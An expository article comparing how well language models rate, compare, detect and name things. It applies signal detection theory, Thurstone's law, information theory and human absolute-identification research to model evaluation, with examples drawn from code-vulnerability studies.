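# Ordinal versus categorical reports in eliciting model knowledge

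## Comparing, rating, detecting and naming

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how text continues, which lets it answer questions in words. Eliciting a model's knowledge means getting it to report what it has picked up about something, such as a document, a planned action, its own last answer, or a change inside itself. An ordinal report places the thing in an order or on a graded scale, with answers such as "stronger", "moderate" or "7 out of 10". A categorical report picks one item from a set with no order, such as the name of a concept. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to perception, has long used much the same tasks with people, asking them to detect a stimulus, identify it, tell it apart from another, or judge its size. People who oversee AI systems ask models all of these kinds of questions, often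 about matters they cannot easily check, so it helps to know which answers to trust.

Suppose a reviewer is using a model to help her assess two pieces of code, A and B. She can ask it which is worse (comparison), how bad A is on a scale from 1 to 5 (rating), whether anything is wrong with A (detection), or what exactly is wrong with A (naming, or identification). Detection gives only a yes or no, without saying what the problem is. Comparison and rating give ordinal reports, and naming gives a categorical one.

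A model can correctly detect a flaw but misidentify it. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a function written in C that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged vulnerable. The fault lay in a call to strncpy, a routine that copies text, which let the program read memory outside its proper bounds. The model blamed a different routine, sprintf, and described the use of strncpy as good practice. A developer who followed this explanation would probably have left the real bug in place. Across ten other models, 30.3% of the correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. Some of these were presumably lucky guesses rather than cases where the models had knowledge they could not name, because half of the test samples were vulnerable and half were patched, so random guessing would have got half the verdicts right.

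### Scales of measurement

The scale of an answer determines which calculations are valid. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished four scales. On a nominal scale, numbers are only names, like football players' numbers, and any two can be swapped without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as the hardness scale for minerals shows which stone is harder but not by how much, so any relabelling that preserves the order works equally well. An interval scale adds equal steps, as in Centigrade and Fahrenheit, where zero is set by convention and converting between the two means multiplying by one constant and adding another. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero. Each successive scale permits more arithmetic. The most common value is meaningful on a nominal scale, but the median requires at least an ordinal scale and the mean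 at least an interval scale. Stevens conceded that psychologists average ordinal ratings anyway and often learn something from it; the average is misleading to the extent that the steps differ in size.

In severity ratings for software flaws, "one level worse" has no fixed size. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System scores a flaw from 0 to 10 and then sorts the score into levels. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) lists these as Low (up to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 and above). Flaws scored 4.0 and 6.9 are both Medium, but a flaw scored 7.0 is High.

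Statisticians have long criticised Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its current users neither answer the early criticisms nor take account of later developments in data analysis. One weakness is that the same property can change type with the purpose. Hair colour is a set of names on a passport form, but one can also order colours by hue. The only part of the scheme that matters for questions to models is its basic distinction between names, which have no order, and grades, which have an order but no guaranteed spacing.

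### Four contrasts

"Which is worse?" and "What exactly is wrong?" differ in four respects at once, and it is easy to run them together.

| Form | Question | Judged against | Answers | Options | About |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which is worse, A or B? | The other item | Ordered | 2 | Magnitude |
| Rating | How bad is A, from 1 to 5? | A standard the model supplies | Ordered | 5 | Magnitude |
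| Detection | Is anything wrong with A? | A standard the model supplies | Ordered (none or some) | 2 | Magnitude |
| Naming | What exactly is wrong with A? | A standard the model supplies | Unordered | Often dozens or more | Content |

If a model does well at comparison and badly at naming, any of the four differences between the tasks could be responsible. Finding out which requires changing one while holding the other three constant.

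A question about magnitude can be relative, such as whether A is worse than B, or absolute, such as whether A is worse than "moderate". Both questions have two possible answers, but the relative one provides the standard, B, while the absolute one relies on the model's own sense of "moderate". If that sense varies from prompt to prompt, the model will have trouble with the absolute question but may still compare A with B well.

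Ordered and unordered answers need a slightly contrived pair. Suppose the reviewer knows that one of five consecutive lines in A is faulty and asks which. Then suppose she asks which of five types of flaw A contains. Each question has five options, and each is about content. But lines come in order, so if the model answers line 3 when the fault is in line 4, she will be looking in nearly the right place. A wrong type need not be near anything. (A catalogue can group flaw types into families, and then some wrong answers are closer relatives than others, but no type is *more* than another.)

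The number of options can change while everything else stays the same. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) asked eight small or older models to name flaws in Linux kernel code and scored the answers at two levels of detail. On flaws from 2025, the best score was 61.0% for the broad family of the flaw and 14.7% for the exact type, with 19 types in the sample. Both are categorical reports about content, so scores can drop sharply without a switch from ordinal to categorical reports. However, a single family accounted for 60.2% of the flaws, so a program that always named that family would have scored almost as well.

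The last distinction is between magnitude and content. "Is anything wrong with A?" and "Does A contain a buffer overflow?" are both yes-or-no questions about one piece of code (a buffer overflow is a write past the end of the memory set aside for some data). The answer to the general question depends only on whether the amount of wrongness is more than zero, while the answer to the specific one depends on which fault is present. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) treats these as separate tasks, and separates both from identifying the type of flaw. Zibaeirad and Vieira tried both questions on the same kernel code and found that mentioning the suspected flaw lowered accuracy by half a point on average. However, most of their models were close to guessing on both questions, so the comparison is not very informative.

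### From activations to an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic transform these lists, and the intermediate values are the model's activations. Anything the model has picked up about code A must be present in the activations in some form before it can affect the answer. At the end the model computes one number, a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If "yes" has a logit of 2, "no" has a logit of 1 and there are no other candidates, "yes" gets 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%, and "no" gets 27%. The program prints either the most probable token or one drawn at random with those probabilities.

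The reviewer sees only the printed word, so a "yes" that had a probability of 51% looks the same to her as one that had 99%. Someone with access to the model's internals can read the probability or train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property directly from the activations. This access matters for any claim about what a model knows, because when a model fails to name a flaw, its activations may contain nothing that identifies the flaw, or they may contain that information without it reaching the answer.

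### Scoring the answers

Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% with two options and 10% with ten. A score of 40% is therefore bad on a two-way question but rather good on a ten-way one. These figures assume the guesser doesn't know which answers are common. Feng and colleagues had eight older models, including GPT-4o, rate the severity of 240 software flaw reports on a five-level scale. Blind guessing would score 20%, but 94 of the reports were Medium, so a program that always answers "Medium" would score 39.17%. The best model, with the best prompt, scored 49.58%, which is about 30 points above blind guessing but only about 10 above always answering "Medium". The second comparison is the fairer test of whether the models were grading anything.

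Response bias is a tendency to give one answer whatever the evidence, and an average can hide it completely. In Zibaeirad and Vieira's kernel test, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1% of the flawed code from before 2025 but cleared only 4.5% of the repaired code. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini flagged only 5.7% of the flawed code but cleared 93.6% of the repaired code. Both models averaged about 50%, which is chance, and neither could tell flawed code from repaired code. A test made up only of flawed code would have made DeepSeek-R1 look very accurate and GPT-4.1-mini look useless.

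Ratings have biases too. The models that Feng and colleagues tested tended to rate too high, with at least 45% of scores above the true level for every prompt. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 reports whose true level was Low. Psychologists have measures that address such problems, including d-prime, which separates sensitivity from response bias, and transmitted information, which puts results from tests with different numbers of options into a common unit, the bit.

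Graded answers have two further properties to measure, and these are independent enough to cause a good deal of confusion. One is discrimination, meaning how well the reports rank one kind of case above another. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model rates three flawed functions 5, 4 and 2, and two sound ones 3 and 1. The flawed function has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs of a flawed function with a sound one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance would give 0.5. Squaring all the ratings would leave the AUROC unchanged because it depends only on their order, so in Stevens's terms it requires only an ordinal scale.

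Calibration, a stricter requirement, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. A common summary, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 50 and gets 40 of them right, and it states 60% on the other 50 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.10 and zero, so the error is 0.05.

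Now suppose that the model gives the same 100 answers but states 70% every time. The answers form a single group whose confidence matches its accuracy exactly, so the calibration error is zero. But every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5, against 0.62 for the model that varied its confidence and was slightly miscalibrated. A model can also rank its answers perfectly and be badly calibrated. If it states 40% on each right answer and 20% on each wrong one, its AUROC is 1 and its calibration error is 0.48. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the point about constant confidence in passing in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, but some models come close to behaving this way. The three small models they sampled bunched their stated confidence at a few high values and went below 50% on fewer than one answer in twenty.

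### The conjecture

One conjecture to test is that models can rate things they cannot name. Its present form comes from *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* by Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025). The researchers added a concept to a small model's activations, and the model was much better at classifying the concept's strength than at naming it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes a similar pattern for detection.

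Results from code review don't lend the idea much initial support. The severity ratings in Feng and colleagues' test beat a constant answer by only about ten points, and most of the models in the kernel test detected flaws at chance. These models were older or smaller, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a question is easy because it asks for a less detailed answer.

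The conjecture needs stricter wording to be falsifiable. It should say that a model's ordinal reports carry information that its categorical reports about the same thing lack, after correcting for chance level and response bias. A raw difference in percentages does not establish this. Neither does a gap that closes when the naming question offers only two names, since the number of options would then explain it. The grades must also track the thing in question rather than something that tends to accompany it. Feng and colleagues traced part of the upward bias in severity scores to the wording of the flaw reports, whose writers often have a reward at stake and describe what a flaw *could* lead to. A model that rates how alarming the prose sounds may produce a plausible ranking of flaws without having graded the flaws themselves.

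## Why naming takes more evidence than comparing

A model that compares well and names badly may be working from equally good evidence in both tasks. Each extra option adds a chance that a wrong answer will happen to look better than the right one, so picking one name out of many takes much stronger evidence than picking the worse of two items. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence, predicts how large the gap in accuracy should be, and only a larger gap needs further explanation.

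### The largest value wins

Suppose a model has to choose the right answer from M options. The theory gives each option an evidence value, a single number for how well that option seems to fit. These values are noisy: a wrong option's value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the right option's value follows the same distribution shifted up by a distance called d′ (d-prime). The model picks the option with the largest value, so it errs whenever a wrong option has a larger value than the right one.

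Language models fit this picture fairly literally. A model that always outputs the most probable token chooses the option with the largest logit. It gives much the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, so the noise is mainly variation between cases and wordings. For a human listener, the noise would also include variation between repetitions.

The chance of a correct answer follows in three steps. Suppose the right option's value is x. One particular wrong option falls below x with probability Φ(x), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. If the wrong options vary independently, all M − 1 of them fall below x with probability Φ(x)^(M−1). Finally, the right option takes values near x with density φ(x − d′), where φ is the height of the curve. Multiplying these and adding up over every possible x gives:

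P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

The calculation is simpler with two options because the right value minus the wrong value is also normally distributed, with a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the difference is positive is therefore Φ(d′/√2). For d′ = 1, that is Φ(0.707), or 76%.

With more options, a computer has to work out the integral. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, listed the d′ that would produce each percentage correct, because the standard table of the time was sometimes wrong in the first decimal place. The percentages below agree with theirs. Their table has no entries for a hundred options, so that column comes from integrating the formula numerically.

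| d′ | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options | 100 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 25% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 76% | 55% | 34% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 67% | 32% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 90% | 68% | 41% |

A d′ of 1 gives a score of 76% on a two-way comparison and 8% on a hundred-way naming test, where 8% is about eight times chance. Someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude, mistakenly, that the model can compare but can't name. According to Hacker and Ratcliff's table, reaching 76% takes a d′ of 2.30 with ten options and 3.58 with 256. The two tests are also informative in different ranges of d′. When d′ rises from 2 to 3, the two-way score rises only from 92% to 98%, while the hundred-way score more than doubles.

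The formula assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting. If they are not, each needs its own curve, and the product of those curves replaces the power of Φ(x), as *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* explains. If eight of the ten options are so implausible that they are never chosen, a d′ of 1 over the one remaining wrong option gives 76% accuracy, not 34%. The number of options is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a naming question is.

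### Thurstone's law

The two-option case is much older than signal detection theory. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that a judge's impression of a specimen fluctuates from one look to the next, and he used the resulting inconsistency as the unit of measurement. His law is:

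S1 − S2 = x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

S1 and S2 are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations of the impressions they produce, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations in those impressions. x12 is the proportion of comparisons that specimen 1 wins, converted to standard deviations on the bell curve. In the simplest case, the two standard deviations are equal and the fluctuations are uncorrelated, and the law reduces to S1 − S2 = 1.4142 x12, which is the two-option formula solved for d′. If specimen 1 wins 76% of the comparisons, x12 is 0.707 and the distance is 1.

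Thurstone's correlation term gives a reason why comparing could be easier than rating. A judge in a generous mood, he observed, sees more merit than usual in both specimens. Such a swing cancels out when the judge compares them, but it distorts a mark given to either one alone. If r is 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 1.41 to 1, and specimens one unit apart come out in the right order 84% of the time instead of 76%. A language model whose idea of "moderate" drifts with the wording of the prompt might benefit in the same way. (Thurstone also described a contrast effect that pushes the correlation down, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.)

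Thurstone's method uses only judgments of "better" and "worse" to build a scale with meaningful distances, which Stevens called an interval scale. The method does not supply a zero, so Thurstone had to choose one specimen as the origin. Similarly, a reviewer cannot learn from comparisons alone, however many they make, whether the better of two pieces of code is any good.

### Moving the criterion

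In detection there is only one item, so its evidence value has no rival to beat. The model needs a cut-off, or criterion, and it answers "yes" when the value exceeds it. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical decision theory*, describe the standard version, in which the values on "nothing there" trials and "something there" trials follow two bell curves a distance d′ apart. The hit rate is the share of real signals that get a "yes", and the false alarm rate is the share of empty trials that do. Converting both rates to standard deviations on the bell curve, written z, gives:

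d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The position of the criterion affects the percentage correct but not the result of this subtraction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people asked whether they have seen certain faces before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 84%. The other recognises 98% but also accepts half of the new ones, for an accuracy of 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they remember the faces equally well, but the second is more willing to say "yes".

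With a d′ of 1, the best criterion for detection lies midway between the curves and gives 69% correct on a balanced test. Moving it 1.5 standard deviations in either direction cuts the score to 57%, although the evidence has not changed. The two-way comparison stays at 76% because a general readiness to see faults raises both items' values equally and doesn't change which is larger. Even with the best criterion, detection scores seven points lower than comparison here, because it uses one noisy value instead of two.

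A two-way choice has its own bias, a preference for one position. Suppose the model adds 1 to the value of whichever item comes first. With d′ = 1, it will be right 92% of the time when the first item is correct and 50% of the time when the second is. If the test balances the order, the bias lowers average accuracy from 76% to 71%, and the gap between the two orders reveals it. If the right answer always came first, the bias would raise the score and look like skill. With more than two options, the standard formula also assumes no bias toward any option, and *Auditory Sketches* notes that breaking this assumption can distort d′.

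For Zibaeirad and Vieira's kernel test, the formula gives a d′ of 0.07 for the small DeepSeek-R1, which flagged nearly everything, and −0.06 for GPT-4.1-mini, which flagged almost nothing. Both values are practically zero, although the models' criteria were at opposite extremes.

The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. Experimenters can draw it without getting anyone to change criterion because, as Ashby and Wenger explain, a rating scale with r points acts as r − 1 criteria at once. A five-point severity scale therefore yields four points on the curve. Ratings can all be too high and still put the items in the right order because a shift in the criteria leaves the evidence unchanged.

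The area under this curve is the AUROC, and Ashby and Wenger prove that it equals the percentage correct in a two-way choice. Both are the probability that a value drawn from the signal distribution exceeds one drawn from the noise distribution. A d′ of 1 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. So if a model's ratings of single items have an AUROC of 0.76 but it gets 84% right when given the same items in pairs, the pairing has helped, perhaps by cancelling a drifting standard. Ties on a coarse rating scale also reduce the area somewhat. Another advantage of the AUROC is that it does not depend on the shape of the distributions, whereas the usual d′ is undefined when their spreads differ.

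### Counting bits

Transmitted information is how much an answer reduces uncertainty about what was presented, measured in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Psychologists use transmitted information to compare how finely people can label sounds or lengths.

Suppose M items are equally likely, the model names the right one with probability p, and its errors spread evenly over the others. Before the answer, the uncertainty is log2 M. After it, the named item has probability p and each of the other M − 1 items has probability (1 − p)/(M − 1). Subtracting the uncertainty that remains gives:

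I = log2 M + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(M − 1))

When d′ = 1, choosing between two options gives 76% correct, so I = 1 − 0.30 − 0.49, or 0.21 bits. Choosing among ten gives 34% correct, so I = 3.32 − 0.53 − 2.49, or 0.30 bits. The ten-option answer is correct less often but carries about 50% more information, because a correct answer rules out nine alternatives instead of one.

Adding options does not always increase the transmitted information, however. With a hundred options and 8.2% correct, it drops to 0.15 bits. Unlike d′, transmitted information depends on the format of the question as well as on the evidence. It measures what the listener receives, so it is better than d′ for choosing which question to ask, though d′ better reflects the evidence the model had.

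The formula understates the information if the errors fall in a pattern. Suppose ten options form a ring and every wrong answer is the option just after the correct one. A score of 34% then carries 2.40 bits, because each answer leaves only two possible correct options. Calculating this requires the full confusion matrix (a grid with a row for each item presented and a column for each answer given), not just the percentage correct.

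### Predicting naming from detection

If detection and naming draw on the same evidence, measuring one should make it possible to predict the other. In *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, Starr, Metz and colleagues (1975) did this for people searching X-ray images for a faint spot. An observer can correctly call an image positive while pointing to the wrong place. They showed how to use the ordinary ROC curve for detection to calculate how often an observer will both detect and locate the spot, and they confirmed the result by experiment. The same calculation applies to naming, with names in place of locations.

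Suppose one of four signals may be present, and each has its own evidence value. The observer says "yes" if the largest value exceeds the criterion, and names the signal that produced it. Let d′ be 2 and the criterion 1.5. When no signal is present, any of the four values can still exceed 1.5 by chance, so the false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(1.5)^4, or 24%. When a signal is present, the hit rate is 1 − Φ(−0.5)Φ(1.5)^3, or 75%. The observer both detects the signal and names it correctly on 66% of these trials, calculated by integrating the M-option formula only over values above 1.5.

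The general version does not require bell curves. Parasuraman, Richer and Beatty (1982), in *Detection and recognition*, state it in terms of the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

P(detected and named) = H − ((M − 1)/M) ∫ (1 − h)/(1 − f) df

Here h and f are the hit and false alarm rates at each point on the ROC curve, and the integral runs from f = 0 to F. It subtracts the trials on which the observer says "yes" but a wrong option has the largest value. The prediction holds only if the signals are equally detectable and their evidence values are independent, so that no two are especially easy to confuse. The observer must also favour no name and use the same evidence for both answers.

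In the example, an observer who answers "no" and then has to guess a name will be right 65% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The largest value fell short of the criterion, but it is still more likely than not to belong to the right option. Correctly naming something after denying having noticed it therefore does not show that there are two mechanisms.

Several experiments supported the prediction. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1975), in *Observer Performance in Detecting Multiple Radiographic Signals*, extended the approach to counting by showing six observers, three of them radiologists, films that contained zero, one or two images of a tiny bead. Curves calculated without any fitting from each observer's performance with a single bead followed the trends in the harder task well, although Metz and colleagues knew of no statistical test for the match. Swets's (1979) project summary in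 *Temporal Factors in Sonar Target Classification* reports that the prediction also held for simple line patterns that observers saw a little at a time. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, Green and Birdsall (1978) also found that recognition could be predicted to a degree from detection.

Parasuraman and colleagues' own listeners named tones less accurately than the theory predicted. Ten people listened for faint tones in noise, rated how sure they were that a tone had been present, and then had to say which tone it was. Across all ratings, listeners with two possible tones named 73% correctly, against a predicted 84%, and those with four named 63%, against 74%. After a doubtful "no", they still named 62% and 52% correctly, above the chance levels of 50% and 25%, as one would expect from a single signal. But the theory did not explain the overall shortfall of 11 points. Forgotten labels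 are an unlikely cause, because the listeners had practised on loud tones until they could recognise each one reliably. Recordings of brain activity also showed an early response that varied with detection but not with naming, and a late response that varied with naming but not with detection. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the two processes were related but "partially independent".

### When one signal is not enough

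Naming can also fall short of the prediction because the options resemble one another. Swets, Green and Getty (1977), in *Identification and Scaling of Complex Visual Patterns*, turned eight underwater sounds into visual patterns and asked three observers to detect and name four of them and reject the other four as background. When the four targets had no feature in common, naming exceeded the prediction by 4 to 9 points. When all four pulsed at a similar rate, it fell short by 4, 12 and 36 points for the three observers. The observers and the task were the same, so the most likely reason for the reversal is that the targets were easier to confuse.

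The same experiment shows that detection can improve while naming gets worse without separate mechanisms, because changing the set of targets changes the evidence available for each task. With the similar targets, the area under the detection curve rose from 0.83 to 0.96, while correct naming dropped from 89% to 78%. Their shared pulse rate made the targets easy to distinguish from the background but hard to tell apart.

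To apply this to a language model, one measures its detection d′ for each item on a fixed list, predicts its naming score on the same list, and checks in the confusion matrix that errors do not cluster on similar items. Open-ended naming is harder to assess because M, the number of options the model is choosing among, is unknown. With a d′ of 3, a score of 41% would match the prediction for a thousand options but be far below the prediction for ten.

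The stronger test is to intervene on the model and see whether detection or naming changes without the other, as researchers have tried to do with injected concepts. The items and options must stay the same, and any change in detection must be in d′, since a shifted criterion alone would alter the detection score. If naming falls below the prediction when the options are about equally confusable, or if an intervention changes detection sensitivity but not naming, a single signal cannot account for both, and separate mechanisms become likely. One possibility is a general mechanism that detects that something is unusual but carries no information about what it is.

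## How people compare, label and name

People can also compare things well but label them badly, and the gap is larger than we would expect just from labeling having more options to choose from. The standard demonstration is absolute identification. A listener hears one tone at a time from a fixed set, say ten tones that differ only in loudness, and has to number it from 1 (softest) to 10 (loudest). The experimenter usually gives the correct number after each answer. The tones are far enough apart that the listener could easily say which of any two is louder, but mistakes become common once the set has more than about five tones.

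According to *A sequential model of two-choice intensity identification* (Johansson and Ulrich, 2025), people can identify perhaps a handful of intensities but may be able to tell hundreds apart by comparing them. Similarly, rats and pigeons learn to choose between two stimuli fairly easily but improve only slowly when they have to judge one stimulus alone.

In 1956 the American psychologist George Miller brought the early experiments together and expressed their results as transmitted information. Listeners never confused two or three pitches and rarely confused four, but they made many mistakes with fourteen. Their answers carried more information as the set grew, up to a ceiling of about 2.5 bits, equivalent to naming about six pitches perfectly. For loudness the ceiling was 2.3 bits, or about five levels. Across all the single attributes Miller had figures for, the mean ceiling was 2.6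 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) lists ceilings from 1.5 to 4.5 bits. Its figures are slightly lower than Miller's for some of the same experiments. The last column below converts bits into the number of levels a person would have to name perfectly to convey that much information.

| Attribute | Ceiling in bits | Equivalent number of levels |
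|---|---|---|
| Intensity of an odour | 1.5 | 3 |
| Saltiness | 1.7 | 3 |
| Pitch | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Loudness | 1.9 to 2.2 | 4 to 5 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5 to 8 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 9 to 11 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8 to 4.5 | 7 to 23 |

### More than noisy hearing

The M-option formula does not explain these ceilings. It assumes that a listener could confuse the right option with any wrong one, whereas in a row of tones only neighbours are close enough to confuse. Suppose each tone's evidence value has a standard deviation of 1, neighbouring tones are 3 units apart, and the listener puts a criterion midway between each pair. The listener names a tone with two neighbours correctly when its value lands within 1.5 units of its mean, which happens 87% of the time. The figure is 93% for the softest and loudest tones, because each has only one neighbour. Accuracy would then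 average 88% for ten tones and 87% for thirty at the same spacing. Transmitted information would have no ceiling either, since each doubling of the set would add about one bit. Doubling the spacing would raise accuracy above 99%.

Listeners get only slightly better at identifying tones when the tones are spaced further apart in frequency. Stewart and colleagues reproduce results for three sets of tones, in which neighbours differed by 3.7%, 5.0% or 7.6%, and the pattern of errors was almost the same in all three. The other stimuli in the set matter much more. People can identify two neighbouring stimuli almost perfectly when those are the only two, but they do considerably worse on the same two within a larger set.

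*Absolute Judgments Are Relative* (Lockhead, 2004) describes a case with only three tones. Two stayed the same across conditions, while the third varied in how much it differed from them. Answers to the two fixed tones became more variable as the third moved further away, in proportion to the square of the range, although one would expect them to become easier to name because listeners would be less likely to confuse them with the third. Three tones are well below any proposed limit on the number of categories, so the number of labels cannot fully explain the result.

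People in these experiments also name the smallest and largest items best and are less accurate towards the middle, partly because an error at the end of the range can go in only one direction. Each answer is also biased towards the previous stimulus and slightly away from the ones before it. Stewart and colleagues know of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this kind. The bias appeared even when two experimenters left out the stimuli and asked people to guess, because the guesses moved towards whatever number the experimenters had just announced as correct. *Belief updating in decision-variable space* notes that the bias tends to grow with the number of possible answers, although in most of the experiments the number of stimuli grew too.

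### Where the precision goes

One family of theories attributes labelling errors to noise in stored magnitudes. In these theories, the listener places a tone's loudness on an internal scale and compares it with remembered boundaries between the labels. If ordinary sensory noise were the only source of error, spacing the tones more widely would improve accuracy. Durlach and Braida therefore added a second source of noise, which arises when the listener works out where in the range a tone lies. They assumed that this noise grows in proportion to the range, so doubling the spacing also doubles the noise and accuracy stays the same. In a later version, the listener measures steps from a remembered anchor at each end of the range, so errors build up towards the middle. Stewart and colleagues object that nobody has given a psychological reason for the proportional noise, and that the theory does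 not explain the pull of the previous trial on the current response.

Another family of models places the limit in the response. Lacouture and Marley suppose that the listener rescales each tone to a position between 0 (the softest tone in the set) and 1 (the loudest), and that a fixed amount of noise then blurs this position. With more labels in the same interval, neighboring labels become harder to tell apart. The rescaling also removes the effect of physical spacing. This accounts well for the ceiling and the advantage of the end items, but it also leaves out the pull.

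Exemplar theories assume that people store a memory of each tone together with its label. The chance of giving a label is the similarity between the current tone and that label's memory, divided by the sum of the similarities to all the memories. People label the end tones more accurately because those tones have fewer similar neighbours. But tones that are further apart are less similar, so accuracy should climb steeply with spacing, and the theories need an extra assumption to prevent this.

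Stewart and colleagues dispense with lasting memories of magnitude. In their relative judgment model, the listener compares each tone with the one before and works out the answer from the difference:

R(n) = F(n−1) + D/λ + ρZ

R(n) is the position of the answer on the response scale, which the listener then rounds to a label. F(n−1) is the correct number for the previous tone, which the listener has just learned. D is the perceived difference between the new tone and the previous one, calculated from the logarithm of the ratio of their physical magnitudes, and λ is the difference that equals one step on the scale. Z is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The multiplier ρ is the number of answers still possible once the listener knows whether the new tone is louder or softer.

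Suppose a listener hears tone 4 and then tone 8 from a set of ten. The listener can tell that the second tone is louder, so six possible answers remain, from 5 to 10. If σ is 0.2, the response has a standard deviation of 6 × 0.2, or 1.2 steps. If the first tone had been number 6, only four possible answers would remain and the standard deviation would be 0.8. A larger set leaves more possible answers on a typical trial, which makes responses noisier. Spacing the tones more widely doesn't reduce this noise, because λ grows with the spacing.

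The pull of the previous trial comes from the further assumption that the current difference mixes with a fraction of earlier ones. If the last three tones were numbers 5, 2 and 6, the true difference is +4 and the one before it was −3. If the fraction for that earlier difference is 0.2, the listener perceives 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4 steps and adds them to 2, which gives 5.4 instead of 6, an error towards the previous tone. If the first tone had been number 9 instead of 5, the answer would have been 4.6. A higher tone two trials back therefore pushes the answer down, as the experiments show.

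Listeners in this task almost never mistake the direction of change from one tone to the next. Stewart and colleagues' own listeners did so on only 1.2% of trials. In another experiment, the group occasionally gave false feedback. *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure* (Stewart and Matthews, 2009) gives the example of a listener who hears tone 3 and is told it was "4". If tone 4 comes next, the listener becomes more likely to call it "5", as one would expect of someone who adds a perceived step to the last number. An experiment with eight loudnesses supports the same account. Each sound was either a pure tone or a hiss, and a switch between the two weakened the previous trial's influence. If that influence only distorted an otherwise absolute judgment, accuracy should have improved after a switch, but it got worse.

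### The dispute over relative judgment

Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected that the model gets large jumps wrong. When tone 10 follows tone 1, nine answers remain possible, so under the model noise should be greatest and accuracy low. But in an experiment with line lengths, people were more accurate after the largest jumps than after medium-sized ones.

Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007) by checking three more data sets, and found the same pattern in all of them. He argued that the critics had used parameters fitted to a summary graph, which discards much of the information. When he fitted the model to each person's answers trial by trial, it did predict better performance after large jumps, because these always end near the edge of the range, where there is less room for error. But it still underestimated the improvement. He then changed the model so that the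 listener sometimes compares the current tone with the one two trials back, when that one is much closer. This improved the fit, but for two of the four data sets the model still underestimated accuracy after large jumps and overestimated it when a stimulus repeated.

Stewart conceded that a model that let the listener refer to any earlier stimulus would in effect be an exemplar model with long-term memory. The two sides may therefore disagree mostly about how long a magnitude stays usable. Stewart and colleagues had already acknowledged awkward evidence for some lasting memory. When experimenters changed the loudness of a whole set from one day to the next, people's answers remained biased towards the previous day's scale.

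In *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, Laming (2023) proposes that listeners register only whether a tone is greater than, less than or about the same as the last, and then adjust their answer by a variable amount. Stewart's relative judgment model, by contrast, requires them to measure the size of each difference. Laming tested four people on ten loudnesses, with 3,000 trials each in every condition. Without feedback, when a tone repeated, the correlation between the two successive answers ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 across the four people, so an error on one trial tended to carry over to the next. The correlation was much lower after a large change in loudness, which suggests that a big difference gives the listener only a vague idea of where the new tone belongs. If Laming is right, listeners choose numbers from 1 to 10 almost entirely by making successive ordinal comparisons.

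Practice can raise the ceiling for some stimuli. For decades psychologists believed it could not, partly because listeners improved little over thousands of trials with tones. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009), in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*, gave people ten sessions with 30 line lengths. In the group that had two attempts at each answer, accuracy rose by 22% and transmitted information by 0.84 bits. In the group that had one attempt, the gains were 19% and 0.76 bits. To stop people from using the edge of the screen as a ruler, the researchers repeated the test in a dark room with pairs of dots. People learned more slowly there, but the gains were still substantial, at 15% and 0.55 bits. No group had levelled off by the end. Because the ceiling depends partly on training, it is risky to assume that a particular number of bits measured in people applies to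 language models.

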